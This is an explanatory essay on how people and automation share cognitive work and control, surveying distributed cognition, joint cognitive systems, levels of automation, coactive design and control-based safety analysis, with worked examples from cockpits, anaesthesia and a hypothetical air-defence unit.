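In *Do socio-technical systems cognise?*, the philosopher Olle Blomberg argues that distributed cognition depends on a claim its supporters rarely defend. His main example is Hutchins's study of navigation on a large navy ship. Two sailors measure the directions of landmarks and report them by telephone to a third, who writes them down. A fourth draws the lines on a chart to find the ship's position. Hutchins attributes perception, memory, error detection and even confirmation bias to this team, and he says he does not mean this only as a metaphor.

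Blomberg asks why the team's work should count as thinking. Some philosophers argue that tools can be part of a person's mind, as a notebook might be part of someone's memory. But that argument depends on having one person at the centre, which the navigation team lacks. Another argument is that a thinking system ends where little information flows. The navigation team does badly on this test because the telephone line linking parts of the team carries little more than a few numbers.

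Blomberg concludes that, as a theory of human cognition, the approach seems to need the team itself to be an agent that can remember, perceive and reason. This is a much stronger claim than saying that the team can make a difference. Critics reply that the sailor with the chart knows where the ship is, so there is nothing more for the team to know.

Blomberg does not say who is right, but he suggests that information might support the stronger claim if it plays a role in the system's work without any member having it in mind. The intermediate scores that software calculates before it labels a radar track as hostile would be a candidate, if nobody ever sees them. The cockpit is a less obvious example, since the pilots understand the card, the markers and the call-outs.

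The other response is to make a weaker claim. Mark Perry, whom Blomberg discusses, treats distributed cognition as a tool for analysing systems whose boundaries the researcher chooses. Ronald Giere keeps "cognition" as a technical term but refuses to say that a team believes or remembers anything. Blomberg himself does not object to following information through a workplace to understand the work or design better tools for it. On this reading, the cockpit is only a unit of analysis, and the only thing that has to change in Hutchins's account of the speeds is the verb "remember".

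This modest version still requires the researcher to say what the system is for. Blomberg cites Victor Kaptelinin and Bonnie Nardi, who observe that the approach suits highly structured systems with an overall goal. Without such a goal, it is hard to describe people's work as solving a problem or to say what counts as an error. Both pilots want to land safely, but in a hospital where managers want shorter stays and doctors want more tests, a researcher who names the system's goal sides with one group.

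### Power and conflicting goals

These theories explain well how competent people with working equipment can produce a bad result, and how a simple marker can greatly reduce a crew's mental effort. They are less useful for explaining who can make others comply. Hutchins describes what the two pilots do but not what happens if a captain ignores a first officer's warning. Stanton's idea of compatible knowledge is also of limited help when someone withholds information on purpose.

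The mining researchers describe the 14 groups on the conventional longwall as competing for the same wage budget. Shared pay removed this competition, which the researchers thought solved the problem, but the miners still had a conflict of interest with management. The seam on the composite longwalls later became thinner and contained more stone, so the men had to move more material for each unit of coal. Their bonus depended only on the coal, and the team could not change this rule by reorganising its shifts.

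Management also had reasons to dislike self-managing groups even when they worked well. AMED's *Sustainability of organisational change* quotes Trist recalling that the regional coal board wanted tighter control and feared the loss of power that more autonomy would bring. Trist and colleagues report that negotiations over composite working lasted a year and might have failed without support from higher management.

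Mumford found similar conflicts in other countries. Norwegian workers generally expected any change from management to be for the worse, while some engineers saw a threat to their status. French unions suspected a new form of exploitation. In Italy the unions led the reforms, but after the economic crisis of 1974 employers went back to rigid, closely controlled work to break the unions. Few of the companies that tried the approach in the 1970s had lasting success with it.

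Some later work in the same tradition addresses disagreement directly. *Sociotechnical Systems Design for the "Digital Coal Mines"* (Austrom and Ordowich, 2018) describes how Calvin Pava adapted the method to non-routine work. He designed the discussions through which people with different views reach decisions, instead of starting from a fixed sequence of tasks.

In *The Rise and Fall of Autonomous Group Working in the British Coal Mining Industry*, Allsop and Wray make the balance of power central to their explanation of group work. They argue that miners kept their autonomy through several changes in pay and technology, but lost it when full automation and surveillance systems arrived together. Cherns had wanted information about the work to go first to the people doing it. Surveillance made the miners' work visible to management, which could then control what the groups had decided for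 themselves.

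## How does joint cognitive systems research describe shared control?

Hutchins described a cockpit by following information through it. Erik Hollnagel and David Woods, who have studied people working with automation since the early 1980s, instead begin by asking whether the crew and its equipment can together keep the aircraft under control when something unexpected happens. They call a unit that can do this a joint cognitive system.

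### One system instead of a user and a machine

Researchers used to study the person, the machine and the interface separately. They treated the person as an information processor who receives signals from the machine, interprets them and sends commands back. Hollnagel and Woods objected that this misses problems that arise from how the parts interact. For example, an aircraft can leave its intended path because the autopilot has changed mode and the display barely shows it, even if the autopilot works as designed and the pilot responds sensibly to everything on the display.

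Hollnagel and Woods therefore define a joint cognitive system by its ability to adjust its behaviour in the light of experience and so keep a situation from becoming disordered. Woltjer, Rankin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Investigating flight crew strategies to cope with unexpected events* that the system in a cockpit consists of both pilots and the automation. This definition avoids the difficulty that Blomberg found in distributed cognition, because a crew and its autopilot don't need to share a mind to keep control together.

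The boundary of the system depends on the purpose of the analysis. In *Joint Cognitive Systems* (2005), Hollnagel and Woods put something inside the boundary if it matters for keeping control and the system can control it. If the purpose is to keep one aircraft on course, the engines and the autopilot are inside. The weather matters too, but nobody can control it, so it belongs to the environment. If the purpose is to keep all the aircraft near an airport apart, the air traffic controllers and their radar are inside as well.

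*Joint Cognitive Human Machine Systems* (2024), from the international federation of air traffic controllers (IFATCA), defines the system more broadly, to include its designers along with the operators and the technology. This is useful in practice because the system can then correct a confusing display instead of treating it as a fixed condition of the work. IFATCA also claims that removing human operators from aviation is not feasible, but it represents some of those operators and offers little evidence.

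### Four modes of control

Hollnagel's Contextual Control Model, which he published in 1993, describes control as a cycle. People act on their current understanding of a process, the process responds, and the response changes their understanding. The quality of control varies with the circumstances, and Hollnagel distinguishes four modes:

| Mode | Goals | Time, as the team experiences it | Checking of results | Choice of the next action |
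|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scrambled | One | Too little | Minimal | More or less random |
| Opportunistic | One or two, which may compete | Only just enough | Limited to concrete effects | Based on habit or whatever stands out |
| Tactical | Several, within limits | Enough | Detailed | Based on plans and experience |
| Strategic | Several | Plenty | Thorough | Based on predictions |

Suppose a patient's heart rate suddenly falls during an operation. In scrambled mode, the anaesthetist tries one thing after another. In opportunistic mode, the anaesthetist responds to the loudest alarm, and in tactical mode follows a known procedure for a slow heart rate. In strategic mode, the anaesthetist also asks what caused the fall and whether the next stage of the operation could cause another.

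Available time strongly influences the control mode, and a shortage of it can reinforce itself. Stanton, Ashleigh and colleagues explain in *Testing Hollnagel's Contextual Control Model* (2001) that a wrong action in scrambled mode uses up time and leaves people feeling that they have even less. A correct action brings the goal closer, so they feel that they have more time and begin to regain control.

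The ability to predict also matters, because people who see a problem coming can prepare while they still have time. They also need a suitable response. Hollnagel cites the "law of requisite variety", which requires a controller to have enough different responses to handle every state the process can get into. A crew that has no response to a fault may lose control even with plenty of time.

Teams can partly control how much time they have. Woltjer and colleagues observed 12 airline crews in a Boeing 747 simulator. Strong wind forced each crew to abandon its landing, the autopilot stopped following the selected heading, and birds then hit the engines. One engine failed, and two others surged and stalled until the crew reduced thrust. One crew turned back towards the runway so early that it had too little time to deal with the engines properly, and its control became scrambled. Another made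 time to run through the procedures and stayed mostly in strategic mode.

Because the model uses perceived time, a crew could also plan calmly while wrongly believing it had plenty of time. The mode describes how a team chooses its actions, and a strategic choice can still be wrong.

### Four loops around one patient

People usually pursue several goals at once, over different periods. Hollnagel's Extended Control Model represents this as four parallel control loops: tracking, regulating, monitoring and targeting. Each loop supplies goals to the loops below it, which send back information that may lead to a change of goal.

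Consider an anaesthetised patient on a ventilator whose surgeon is operating on a weakened artery in the brain. The ventilator delivers 12 breaths of 500 millilitres a minute, and the anaesthetist wants to keep the carbon dioxide in the exhaled air at a pressure of about 40 millimetres of mercury. With these illustrative figures, the loops look like this:

| Loop | Goal | Sensing | Evaluation | Action |
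|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking | Deliver each breath as set | The ventilator measures flow and pressure | The ventilator compares the breath with the setting | The ventilator adjusts the flow of gas |
| Regulating | Keep carbon dioxide near 40 | A gas analyser measures the exhaled air | The anaesthetist compares the reading with the target | The anaesthetist changes the ventilator settings |
| Monitoring | Keep the patient stable and the plan on course | Monitors show trends, and the surgeon reports progress | The anaesthetist judges whether the plan still suits the patient | The anaesthetist revises the plan and its targets |
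| Targeting | Repair the artery without harming the brain | The surgeon and anaesthetist exchange what they know | They weigh the risks of the available options | They change the priorities for the operation |

Suppose the brain is swollen and the surgeon needs more room. Lowering the patient's carbon dioxide narrows the blood vessels in the brain, which makes room but can reduce the brain's blood supply. In the targeting loop, the surgeon and anaesthetist agree that better access is worth this risk for a short time. In the monitoring loop, the anaesthetist plans to lower the carbon dioxide to about 34 until the surgeon reaches the artery, and to watch the blood pressure closely.

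This new figure becomes the goal of the regulating loop. If the patient produces carbon dioxide at a constant rate and each breath stays the same size, the carbon dioxide level is inversely proportional to the number of breaths per minute. The anaesthetist raises the rate from 12 to 14, because 40 × 12/14 is about 34. In the tracking loop, the ventilator then delivers a breath roughly every 4.3 seconds instead of every 5.

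Information also travels upwards. If the patient's lungs become stiffer, the ventilator may reach its pressure limit before delivering 500 millilitres. Carbon dioxide then rises, and the anaesthetist tries other settings. If none works, the plan has to change, and the surgeon may have to manage with less room.

Each of the four loops involves sensing, evaluation and action in pursuit of a goal, so the loops do not correspond one-to-one with the four functions. Who does the sensing therefore depends on the loop. The action in one loop often sets the goal for the next, as when the anaesthetist changes the breathing rate. The ventilator senses, evaluates and acts in the tracking loop, but it does not help decide what it should deliver.

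Automation can take over a whole loop or just one function within it. A ventilator that adjusted its own rate to keep carbon dioxide at 34 would run the regulating loop, while the anaesthetist would still choose the target. Software that predicts a patient's blood pressure would help only with evaluation in the monitoring loop. According to *The Cognitive Transaction* (Warner, Stucky and colleagues, 2026), tools that predict changes in circulation are already in use in operating rooms at major health systems.

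In the 747 simulator, crews did better when they moved regularly between loops, by carrying out a decision, checking the result and returning to the plan. One poorly rated crew discussed its engines at length but did little about them. Woltjer and colleagues found the opposite problem in a second experiment, in which ten crews flew a simulated Airbus A330. After an engine problem and a lightning strike, each crew had to choose where to land while bad weather approached Amsterdam. In the first five minutes after cancelling the flight, crews that landed in Amsterdam spent nearly half of their activity on immediate actions, compared with under a quarter for crews that diverted to Brussels. Some of the Amsterdam crews were so occupied with the engines and the descent that they discussed other airports only when they had almost arrived.

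### What working together requires

The loops show where one member's work depends on another's, but not how people coordinate. Klein, Feltovich and colleagues, including Woods, studied this by extending the psychologist Herbert Clark's analysis of conversation to other kinds of work. In *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity* (2004), they call an activity joint when the parties intend to work together and what each does depends on what the others do.

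Their opening example also takes place during an operation on an artery in the brain. A senior anaesthetist returns from checking on another case, glances at the monitors and remarks that the patient's heart is fast. The trainee answers that this is better than slow. The senior doctor can infer from this that the heart rate had fallen and that the trainee's treatment had pushed it up too far. They can then look for the cause of the original fall.

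Such a short exchange works because of common ground, the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions the parties share. Klein and colleagues say that people have to maintain common ground by updating each other, watching for misunderstandings and repairing them. As in Stanton's theory of situation awareness, the parties do not all need to know the same things.

The parties also need what Klein and colleagues call a Basic Compact, a usually unstated agreement to cooperate. Each party agrees to compromise on its own immediate goals and to tell the others if it can no longer take part. For example, a driver who leads a friend home from a party slows down and avoids running red lights. The friend should signal before turning off to find his own way, or the driver may circle back to look for him.

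Joint activity also requires that the parties can predict each other reasonably well and redirect each other when conditions change. Klein and colleagues describe a simulator study by Nadine Sarter and Woods in which predictability failed. Pilots had programmed height limits for their approach when air traffic control moved them to a parallel runway. Entering the new runway deleted the limits, although they still applied, and the only sign was that two indications disappeared from the displays. Of the 18 experienced pilots, four never noticed or understood what had happened, and 12 of the other 14 were too late to prevent the aircraft from breaking a limit.

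### Which requirements do present AI systems meet?

In 2004, Klein and colleagues thought that no existing or foreseeable automation could fully enter into a Basic Compact with people. One of their examples was that route-planning websites could find the fastest route but not the least confusing one, which depends on what the traveller already knows. This example is now out of date, because a language model can ask the traveller which landmarks they recognise.

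Asking questions helps to build common ground, but the parties must also notice when they have lost it. In his presentation *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate*, Woods (2025) warns of literal-minded systems that cannot tell whether their model of the world matches their actual situation. Such a system may take actions that suit its model but not the situation, and give its partners no warning because it has detected nothing wrong.

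Systems can become less predictable as they become more capable. Klein and colleagues note that a system that adapts to its user becomes harder for the user to predict. The user may then be reluctant to adapt in return, in case the two adjustments conflict.

People can redirect a machine by changing its instructions or restricting it from outside, which is easier than sharing common ground with it. But they need to know what it is currently doing. Woods reports that Michael Rayo and colleagues re-analyzed 18 aviation incidents and accidents and found that crews could be unsure which person or system had authority over which function. Changes in how the automation was set up could also be hidden from them. This is only indirect evidence about language models, but a model that switches between tools without telling the user could cause the same confusion.

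### Turning the requirements into design rules

Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo (2025), in *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration*, turned this research into 14 rules of thumb for designers. They grouped the rules under five functions:

| Function | What designers should provide |
|---|---|
| Detecting events | Signals that people can identify and tell apart; data arranged so that patterns stand out |
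| Making sense of them | Displays that match the complexity and uncertainty of the situation; current data shown with past values and expectations |
| Adapting | Interruptions no stronger than necessary; full human control; freedom to take on more or less of the work |
| Shifting perspective | The overall picture together with the details; easy movement between views |
| Coordinating | A general explanation of how the system works; reasons for each output; clear modes and mode changes; predictable behaviour; signs that the system has misread the situation |

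The last rule in the table deals with the problem Woods describes. If a leaking tube made the carbon dioxide reading too low, a ventilator that adjusted to it would slow the patient's breathing while the true level rose. The ventilator could not report this error because it would not have detected it. Jalaeian and colleagues recommend showing a system's interpretation beside related information so a person can notice any mismatch.

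Jalaeian and colleagues derived a first version of the rules from a review of 120 articles, then revised it after eight practitioners used it to evaluate five designs. Thirteen other practitioners each scored two technologies from 1 to 5 on how well they followed each rule and commented on the wording, which led to another revision. This process improved the rules as a checklist, but it did not test whether people work better with technology that follows them. The researchers call for evaluation in practice.

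Woods mentions a study that gives some reason to doubt the rules on explanation. In it, an AI system's explanations did not improve joint performance, and the system's help was sometimes harmful, depending on how difficult the problem was. Woods gives no figures, so it is hard to judge how widely the result applies, but it suggests that designers should test explanations with users instead of assuming they will help.

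Nursing researchers have also begun to examine the framework. *From Joint Cognitive Systems to Human–AI Joint Cognitive Systems* (2026), an article in *Nursing Science Quarterly*, critiques it using Meleis's model for evaluating theories and applies it to risk assessment in obstetric anaesthesia. Risk assessment relies less on the fast loops than ventilation does. An assessment before the birth mainly informs monitoring and targeting, by helping staff choose a plan and decide which risks to prepare for. Such a critique can show whether the concepts suit the work, but a clinical study would be needed to show whether using them makes childbirth safer.

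### Can anyone test the framework?

Researchers can adapt the loops to fit almost any observation, so a poor fit need not count against the model. Hollnagel and Woods say that the exact number of loops is not essential, and Woltjer and colleagues tried three and five before settling on four. In the second experiment, they renamed the loops and divided planning into short-term and long-term. When plots of the two kinds of planning still showed no clear pattern, they analysed the decisions further and identified four strategies.

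Woltjer and colleagues argue that their classifications are valid because they agree with ratings by three industry experts. For example, a crew that worked in tactical and strategic modes carried out 71 per cent of the experts' desired actions when managing the engines and 75 per cent during the second approach. A crew whose control was largely scrambled carried out 14 and 13 per cent.

However, the researchers analysed only nine of the 12 crews, chosen from near the top and bottom of the ratings, so the pattern probably looks clearer than it would across all 12. The two measures also overlap, because the experts gave credit for reviewing the aircraft's condition and the available options, and careful evaluation is part of the definition of the higher modes. Similarly, one of the six items in the A330 crews' anticipation score was not landing at Amsterdam, so it is unsurprising that the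 crews that went to Brussels scored higher. Woltjer and colleagues ran no statistical test because they did not consider the two scales comparable.

Stanton and colleagues tested a more specific prediction, that teams move through the modes in order. They asked 24 teams of four to balance supply and demand in a simulated gas network and classified each minute of video by mode. Of 280 changes of mode, only five skipped a mode. Three of these went directly from tactical to scrambled control, which Hollnagel's model allows.

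This prediction could have failed, so at least part of the framework is testable. But the result is less impressive than it looks, because a researcher who watches a team minute by minute may tend to give consecutive minutes adjacent labels. A second researcher checked only three of the 24 recordings, and the two sets of labels correlated at 0.79.

Broader claims are harder to test. Ohio State's research programme page, *Joint Human-AI Systems*, claims that well-designed joint systems outperform people or AI alone. No result could refute this if any joint system that performs worse counts as badly designed. The claim that researchers must study people and machines as one system has a similar weakness, so it is better to judge it by whether it helps them find problems they would otherwise miss. The deleted height limits are an example of such a problem, because the software worked as its designers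 intended and the pilots' expectation was reasonable.

### Does "team" overstate what machines do?

The computer scientist William Clancey objects to calling people and software agents a team. He argues that their coordination is shallow because the software works towards goals that others constructed for it. In his view, true collaboration requires a kind of consciousness that lets each party have projects of its own, so he prefers to call the software an assistant.

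Klein and colleagues agree that machines cannot be team members in the way people are, and compare even a future agent to a young child who takes things literally and misses much of what is happening. They still use the term because it reminds designers what a good partner would do, such as announcing a change of plan. But their own definition of joint activity requires the parties to intend to work together. On Davidson's account of intention, the runway software does not meet this condition, and a much better version would not meet it either.

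Clancey's objection does not apply if "team" means only that people and machines depend on each other's work, as in the National Academies' definition. The word is still risky in practice, because people may expect a machine called a team member to do its share of the coordination. Klein and colleagues acknowledge that the human has to make up for whatever the machine cannot contribute. In the runway study, the pilots had to remember the height limits after the software deleted them.

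## How can the division of functions in a particular team be mapped?

Analysts have several methods for recording who does what in a team and how its members depend on each other. Each method leaves something out, so it helps to apply them all to the same case. The case here is an invented version of the air-defence unit, with five members:

- a radar, whose software labels each object as friendly, hostile or unknown
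- an operator, who watches the display, can correct the labels and reports to the commander
- a commander, who decides whether to fire
- a launcher, which fires a missile and guides it to the target
- a headquarters, which sets the rules of engagement and holds the schedule of civilian flights

The unit normally waits for the commander's order. The commander can also switch it to an automatic mode, in which the launcher fires at any object labelled hostile unless the commander stops it in time.

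### Comparing people with machines

In 1951 the American psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on the future of air traffic control. He and his nine co-authors wanted a general answer to the question of how to divide work between people and machines, so they listed what each did better at the time. De Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, reprint all 11 statements, which say roughly this:

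| People were better at | Machines were better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting faint light or sound | Responding quickly, and applying great force smoothly and precisely |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Holding information briefly and then erasing it completely |
| Keeping a lot of information for a long time and recalling what is relevant | Deductive reasoning, including calculation |
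| Inductive reasoning | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgement | |

The list later became known as MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at". If a designer applied it literally to the air-defence unit, the radar would scan the sky because that is routine work, the launcher would provide the fast and forceful response, and the commander would exercise judgement.

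It is harder to say who should label the objects. In 1951 this would have been the operator's job, because it requires recognising patterns, but software can now do much of it. The Fitts report allowed for such changes by warning that nobody could foresee what machines people would build. In 2011, de Winter and Dodou cited computers that surpassed people at recognising faces and reading lips in certain circumstances.

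De Winter and Dodou defend the list as a theory of what people automate, rather than as a design procedure. They think it captures the most important regularity, that people automate a function when a machine performs it better. The radar and the launcher fit this pattern. But the list doesn't help if the software and the operator are equally good at labelling objects, or if both are bad at it. Fitts wrote in 1962 that making a list had been a trap, and called the effort "trivial and somewhat misleading".

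Comparing people with machines may also affect how engineers treat people. According to *The ironies of human factors* (2025), human engineering tried from the start to make people perform more reliably, like the machines they were compared with.

### Stages and levels of automation

Fitts's list assigns each function to either a person or a machine, but a designer can also automate part of a function. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore divides work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. Each stage has its own level of automation.

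The levels come from a scale that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published in 1978:

1. The computer gives no help.
2. It offers a full set of options.
3. It narrows the options down to a few.
4. It recommends one option.
5. It carries out its recommendation if a person approves.
6. It gives a person limited time to veto the recommendation, then carries it out.
7. It acts and then informs the person.
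8. It acts and informs the person only if asked.
9. It acts and itself determines whether to inform the person.
10. It decides and acts without involving anyone.

The scale mainly describes decisions about what to do, so the levels of the other stages are rougher estimates. For the air-defence unit, the result looks like this:

| Stage | Function | Who does it | Level when waiting for an order | Level in automatic mode |
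|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Sensing | The radar, with settings from the operator | High | High |
| Analysing information | Evaluation | The software, with corrections from the operator | Medium | High, since the launcher may fire before anyone checks the label |
| Selecting a decision | Partly evaluation, partly goal setting | The software proposes a target, and the commander approves or vetoes it | 5 | 6 |
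| Carrying out the decision | Action | The launcher | High | High |

Going from level 5 to level 6 moves the commander from in the loop to on the loop. The table also shows that this step makes the analysis stage more important. A wrong label at level 6 leads to a launch unless the commander notices the error in time, whereas at level 5 the commander would first have to accept the label.

The scheme has no separate stage for goal setting. The commander's choice to destroy a particular object counts as selecting a decision, but the scheme leaves out the headquarters' decisions about which town to protect and how much risk to airliners to accept. A designer could therefore fill in the whole table without considering the headquarters.

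It is still useful to consider each stage separately. In *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026) call the ten-level scale canonical and note that authority may differ between stages. They observe that people who delegate long tasks to AI agents often specify the outcome much more clearly than the division of authority. For example, someone may want an agent to gather information freely but expect to make the important decisions themselves.

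Parasuraman and colleagues present their scheme as an objective basis for deciding what to automate and how far. They propose criteria such as the operator's workload and the consequences of a wrong action, but designers still have to weigh these against each other. *To automate or not to automate* (2023) argues that such taxonomies are largely descriptive and don't really explain how or why to give a task to a person or a machine. In the air-defence unit, the scheme clearly distinguishes level 5 from level 6, but the choice between them depends on how often the software is wrong and how long the commander needs to notice an error.

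Naikar and colleagues (2023) raise a more basic objection in *Designing human-AI systems for complex settings*, that the levels make doubtful assumptions about both partners. Approving or vetoing a proposal is only useful if the person can judge it. Go and chess grandmasters have sometimes been unable to tell in time whether a computer's move was brilliant or a mistake. A commander with 20 seconds to assess a label may have similar difficulty.

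The scale also assumes that the machine can produce good options. Naikar and colleagues describe a study of military transport planning by Emilie Roth and colleagues, in which the computer's options were usually out of date because circumstances, including the commander's priorities, had changed. Planners did better when they could adjust the program's settings and add their own options, because they then considered more solutions than they might have found alone. None of the scale's ten levels describes this arrangement well.

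Jamieson and Skraaning agree with the researcher David Kaber that models of this kind may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. These models come from theories of how one person processes information. Jamieson and Skraaning expect other factors to affect the results too.

### How automation changes the remaining work

Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, argue that dividing tasks between people and machines cannot work as a method, because automation transforms what people do and forces them to adapt their skills and routines. If the software takes over the labelling of objects, the operator has one task fewer but must now watch for rare errors, learn which objects the software confuses, decide when to overrule it and explain its labels to the commander. The operator also gets less practice at reading the raw radar signal, a skill they will need if the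 software fails.

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) makes the related point that automating industrial plants may expand the problems with the human operator instead of eliminating them.

De Winter and Dodou reply that the Fitts report already contained these warnings. It urged "great caution" about assuming that people could monitor complex automatic machines and take over when the machines broke down. It also predicted that pilots who relied too much on the autopilot could lose some of their manual flying skill. So the criticism applies more to designers who used only the list than to the report.

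Dekker and Woods would rather ask how to make people and machines "get along together". De Winter and Dodou object that this does not tell an engineer whether to automate a given function. They are right that somebody has to decide whether the software will label objects, but a map drawn before automation cannot show the tasks that automation will create. Parasuraman and colleagues themselves say that automation changes human activity rather than merely replacing it. Designers therefore need to watch operators use the new system and then redraw the map.

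### Who can help with each task

Coactive design starts from the ways team members can help each other. Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw, Paul Feltovich and colleagues set out the method in *Coactive Design* (2014). Feltovich had also worked on the account of joint activity in which partners must be able to predict and redirect each other. Coactive design turns those conditions into design requirements.

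Analysts first break the work down into tasks and the abilities each task requires. They then rate each member who might perform a task as able to do it alone, able to do it alone but not fully reliably, able to contribute with help, or unable to do it. They also rate everyone else as a possible helper, whose support might be impossible, essential, or optional but useful for speed or reliability. Finally, they ask what the performer and the helper must be able to observe, predict and direct for the help to work.

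A simplified table for the air-defence unit might look like this:

| Task | Who can do it | Who can support it | Who can observe it | Who can redirect it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect an object | The radar | The operator, by adjusting its settings | The operator | The operator |
| Label the object | The software or the operator, neither fully reliably | Headquarters, with the flight schedule | The operator, who sees the label but not the reasons for it | The operator |
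| Order an interception | The commander | The operator, with a report | The operator, and headquarters if the commander calls | Headquarters, if it hears in time |
| Hit the object | The launcher | The radar, with updated positions | The commander and the operator | The commander, until it is too late to abort |

The second row shows a problem that the levels of automation did not reveal. Headquarters has a schedule of which airliners are due, and checking the labels against it could make them more reliable. But nobody can do this, because headquarters cannot see the labels and the operator cannot see the schedule. Putting the schedule on the operator's display would fix this without changing the level of automation at any stage.

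Johnson's team used the method to design the operators' interface for a humanoid robot that came second in the 2015 robotics challenge run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. This is encouraging, but it is only one competition result, and it also reflects the robot's hardware and its programmers' skill. The ratings also depend on the analysts' judgement. If they wrongly believe that the operator can read the raw radar signal, the table will incorrectly list the operator as able to help.

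According to Naikar and colleagues, existing models of people and automation generally take too little account of the work itself. They start from a predefined set of tasks, and then allocate the tasks or define how they depend on each other. Such an analysis of the air-defence unit would probably leave out any task needed only in a situation nobody has yet imagined.

### Which allocations are possible

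Cognitive work analysis postpones the question of who does what. The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen and his colleagues developed this framework, and Kim Vicente extended it. Naikar and colleagues propose using it to design systems of people and AI. It consists of five analyses:

| Analysis | What it asks | In the air-defence unit |
|---|---|---|
| Work domain | What is the system for, and what do its resources and surroundings allow? | Protecting a town without endangering airliners, given the terrain, the radar's range and the supply of missiles |
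| Activity | What does the work require in situations that recur? | Detecting objects, labelling them, deciding whether to fire, intercepting |
| Strategies | In what ways could someone or something do it? | Labelling an object by its speed and height, by its identification signal, or by checking the flight schedule |
| Social organisation and cooperation | Who could do it? | The software, the operator or headquarters could label objects |
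| Actor competencies | What abilities would they need? | The operator needs practice with the raw signal, and headquarters needs the radar data |

The first three analyses do not distinguish between people and machines, so the current division of work does not limit the options too early. Analysts can also consider strategies that people avoid because they take too long but that software might make practical.

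The fourth analysis identifies who *could* do the work, rather than who does it now or who should. Suppose the software, the operator and headquarters can each label objects. Any one of them can do it alone, any two can do it together, or all three can, which gives seven possibilities. If either the commander or headquarters can order an interception, there are 7 × 2 = 14 possible arrangements, while the unit's written plan might contain only one. If the connection to headquarters fails, three remain, because the commander must give the order and the labelling must be done by the software, the operator or both.

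Naikar and colleagues want designers to support many of these arrangements, so that the team can reorganise itself when something unexpected happens. They cite field studies of people already doing this. Crews on US Navy aircraft carriers moved from a formal hierarchy to flatter, informal arrangements without anyone planning the change. In another study, most of the firefighters interviewed reported breaking standard procedures to serve the organisation's overall goals.

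In a hypothetical ambulance service, software chooses the fastest route, but a dispatcher overhears that a road is blocked and suggests a detour. At the blockage, the driver sees a way around it through a golf course and takes it, and the software calculates a new route from there. The software, the dispatcher and the driver each contributed to the final route.

Such improvisation is riskier in an air-defence unit. The operator may be physically able to launch a missile if the commander does not answer, but that is a poor reason to allow it. The analysis can account for this, but only if analysts deliberately add the rules about who may authorise force as a limit on the possible arrangements.

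Designers have used parts of the framework for several real systems, including self-organising crews for maritime surveillance aircraft, but Naikar and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet demonstrated it for self-organising systems of people and AI. Doing all five analyses for a large organisation would also take a lot of work.

### How a command can become unsafe

A team with capable members and a sensible division of tasks can still shoot down an airliner. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, treats such accidents as failures of control. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), she describes an organisation as a hierarchy of controllers that send commands down and receive feedback from below. Each controller acts on a "process model", its picture of what it controls. This model consists of beliefs in a person and of stored data and rules in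 a program.

The air-defence unit's control structure includes these relationships:

| Controller | Commands | Feedback | What its process model must get right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headquarters | Rules of engagement, sent to the commander | The commander's reports | Which rules the commander is following |
| Commander | Orders to fire or hold fire, and the choice of mode | The operator's reports and the launcher's status | What the object is, and which mode is on |
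| Operator | Radar settings and corrected labels | The display | How reliable the picture is |
| Launcher's software | Steering signals to the missile | The positions of the missile and the target | Where the target is going |

Analysts then examine each command for four ways in which it could be unsafe:

1. **The controller does not give a command that safety requires.** A missile approaches the town, but the commander gives no order to fire.
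2. **The controller gives a command that creates a danger.** The commander orders the launcher to fire at an airliner.
3. **The command comes too early, too late or in the wrong order.** The commander orders the launch before a friendly aircraft has left the area.
4. **The command ends too soon or lasts too long.** The commander leaves the automatic mode on after the attack is over and civilian flights have resumed.

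Next, they look for reasons why a controller might do each of these things. In the fourth case, perhaps headquarters reopened the airspace and sent a message that the commander never received. The commander still believes the airspace is closed to airliners, so it is reasonable to leave the automatic mode on. The unit can therefore be dangerous even when the radar, launcher and software all work as designed. Headquarters could require an acknowledgement of every airspace change, or designers could make the automatic mode switch itself off after a set time.

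Analysts also consider safe commands that go wrong after they are given, such as an order to hold fire that does not reach the launcher. They therefore examine the connections between team members as well as the members' decisions.

The method does not estimate how likely these failures are. It also depends on someone first deciding which losses matter, and those losses can conflict. If the label is "unknown", holding fire may endanger the town and firing may endanger an airliner. The analysis will list both dangers, but headquarters still has to decide how much of one risk to accept in order to reduce the other.

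### Counting the links

Network analysis represents a team as points joined by lines and measures the pattern of those lines. Suppose the unit has four two-way links: radar–operator, operator–commander, commander–launcher and headquarters–commander. Its five members could form 5 × 4 / 2 = 10 links, so the network's density, the share of possible links that exist, is 4/10.

A second measure, betweenness, shows how often a member lies on the shortest path between two others. Leaving out the commander, the other four members form six pairs:

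| Pair | Shortest path |
|---|---|
| Radar and operator | Direct |
| Radar and launcher | Through the operator and the commander |
| Radar and headquarters | Through the operator and the commander |
| Operator and launcher | Through the commander |
| Operator and headquarters | Through the commander |
| Launcher and headquarters | Through the commander |

The commander lies on five of the six paths. For the operator, the six pairs are those among the radar, commander, launcher and headquarters, and the operator lies on the three paths that start at the radar. The radar, launcher and headquarters lie on none, because each has only one link.

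If the commander becomes unreachable, the radar and operator can still exchange information, but the launcher and headquarters are each cut off. A direct link between headquarters and the operator would raise the density to 5/10 and reduce the commander's share from five paths to three, while the operator's share would stay at three. Headquarters could then send the operator the flight schedule even if the commander were busy, which is the same improvement identified using coactive design.

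However, these figures do not depend on what anyone says. For example, on Monday the radar might detect a missile, the software label it hostile, the operator report it and the commander order the launcher to fire. On Tuesday the same messages might pass between the same members, but the object is an airliner. In both cases the density is 4/10 and the commander lies on five of the six paths, even though one is a successful defence and the other a disaster.

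An analyst also has to check what each message said, whether it was true and whether the recipient understood it. Counting messages as well as links would not replace these checks, because if the operator repeated the false report three times, the link to the commander would only look stronger.

### Choosing a method

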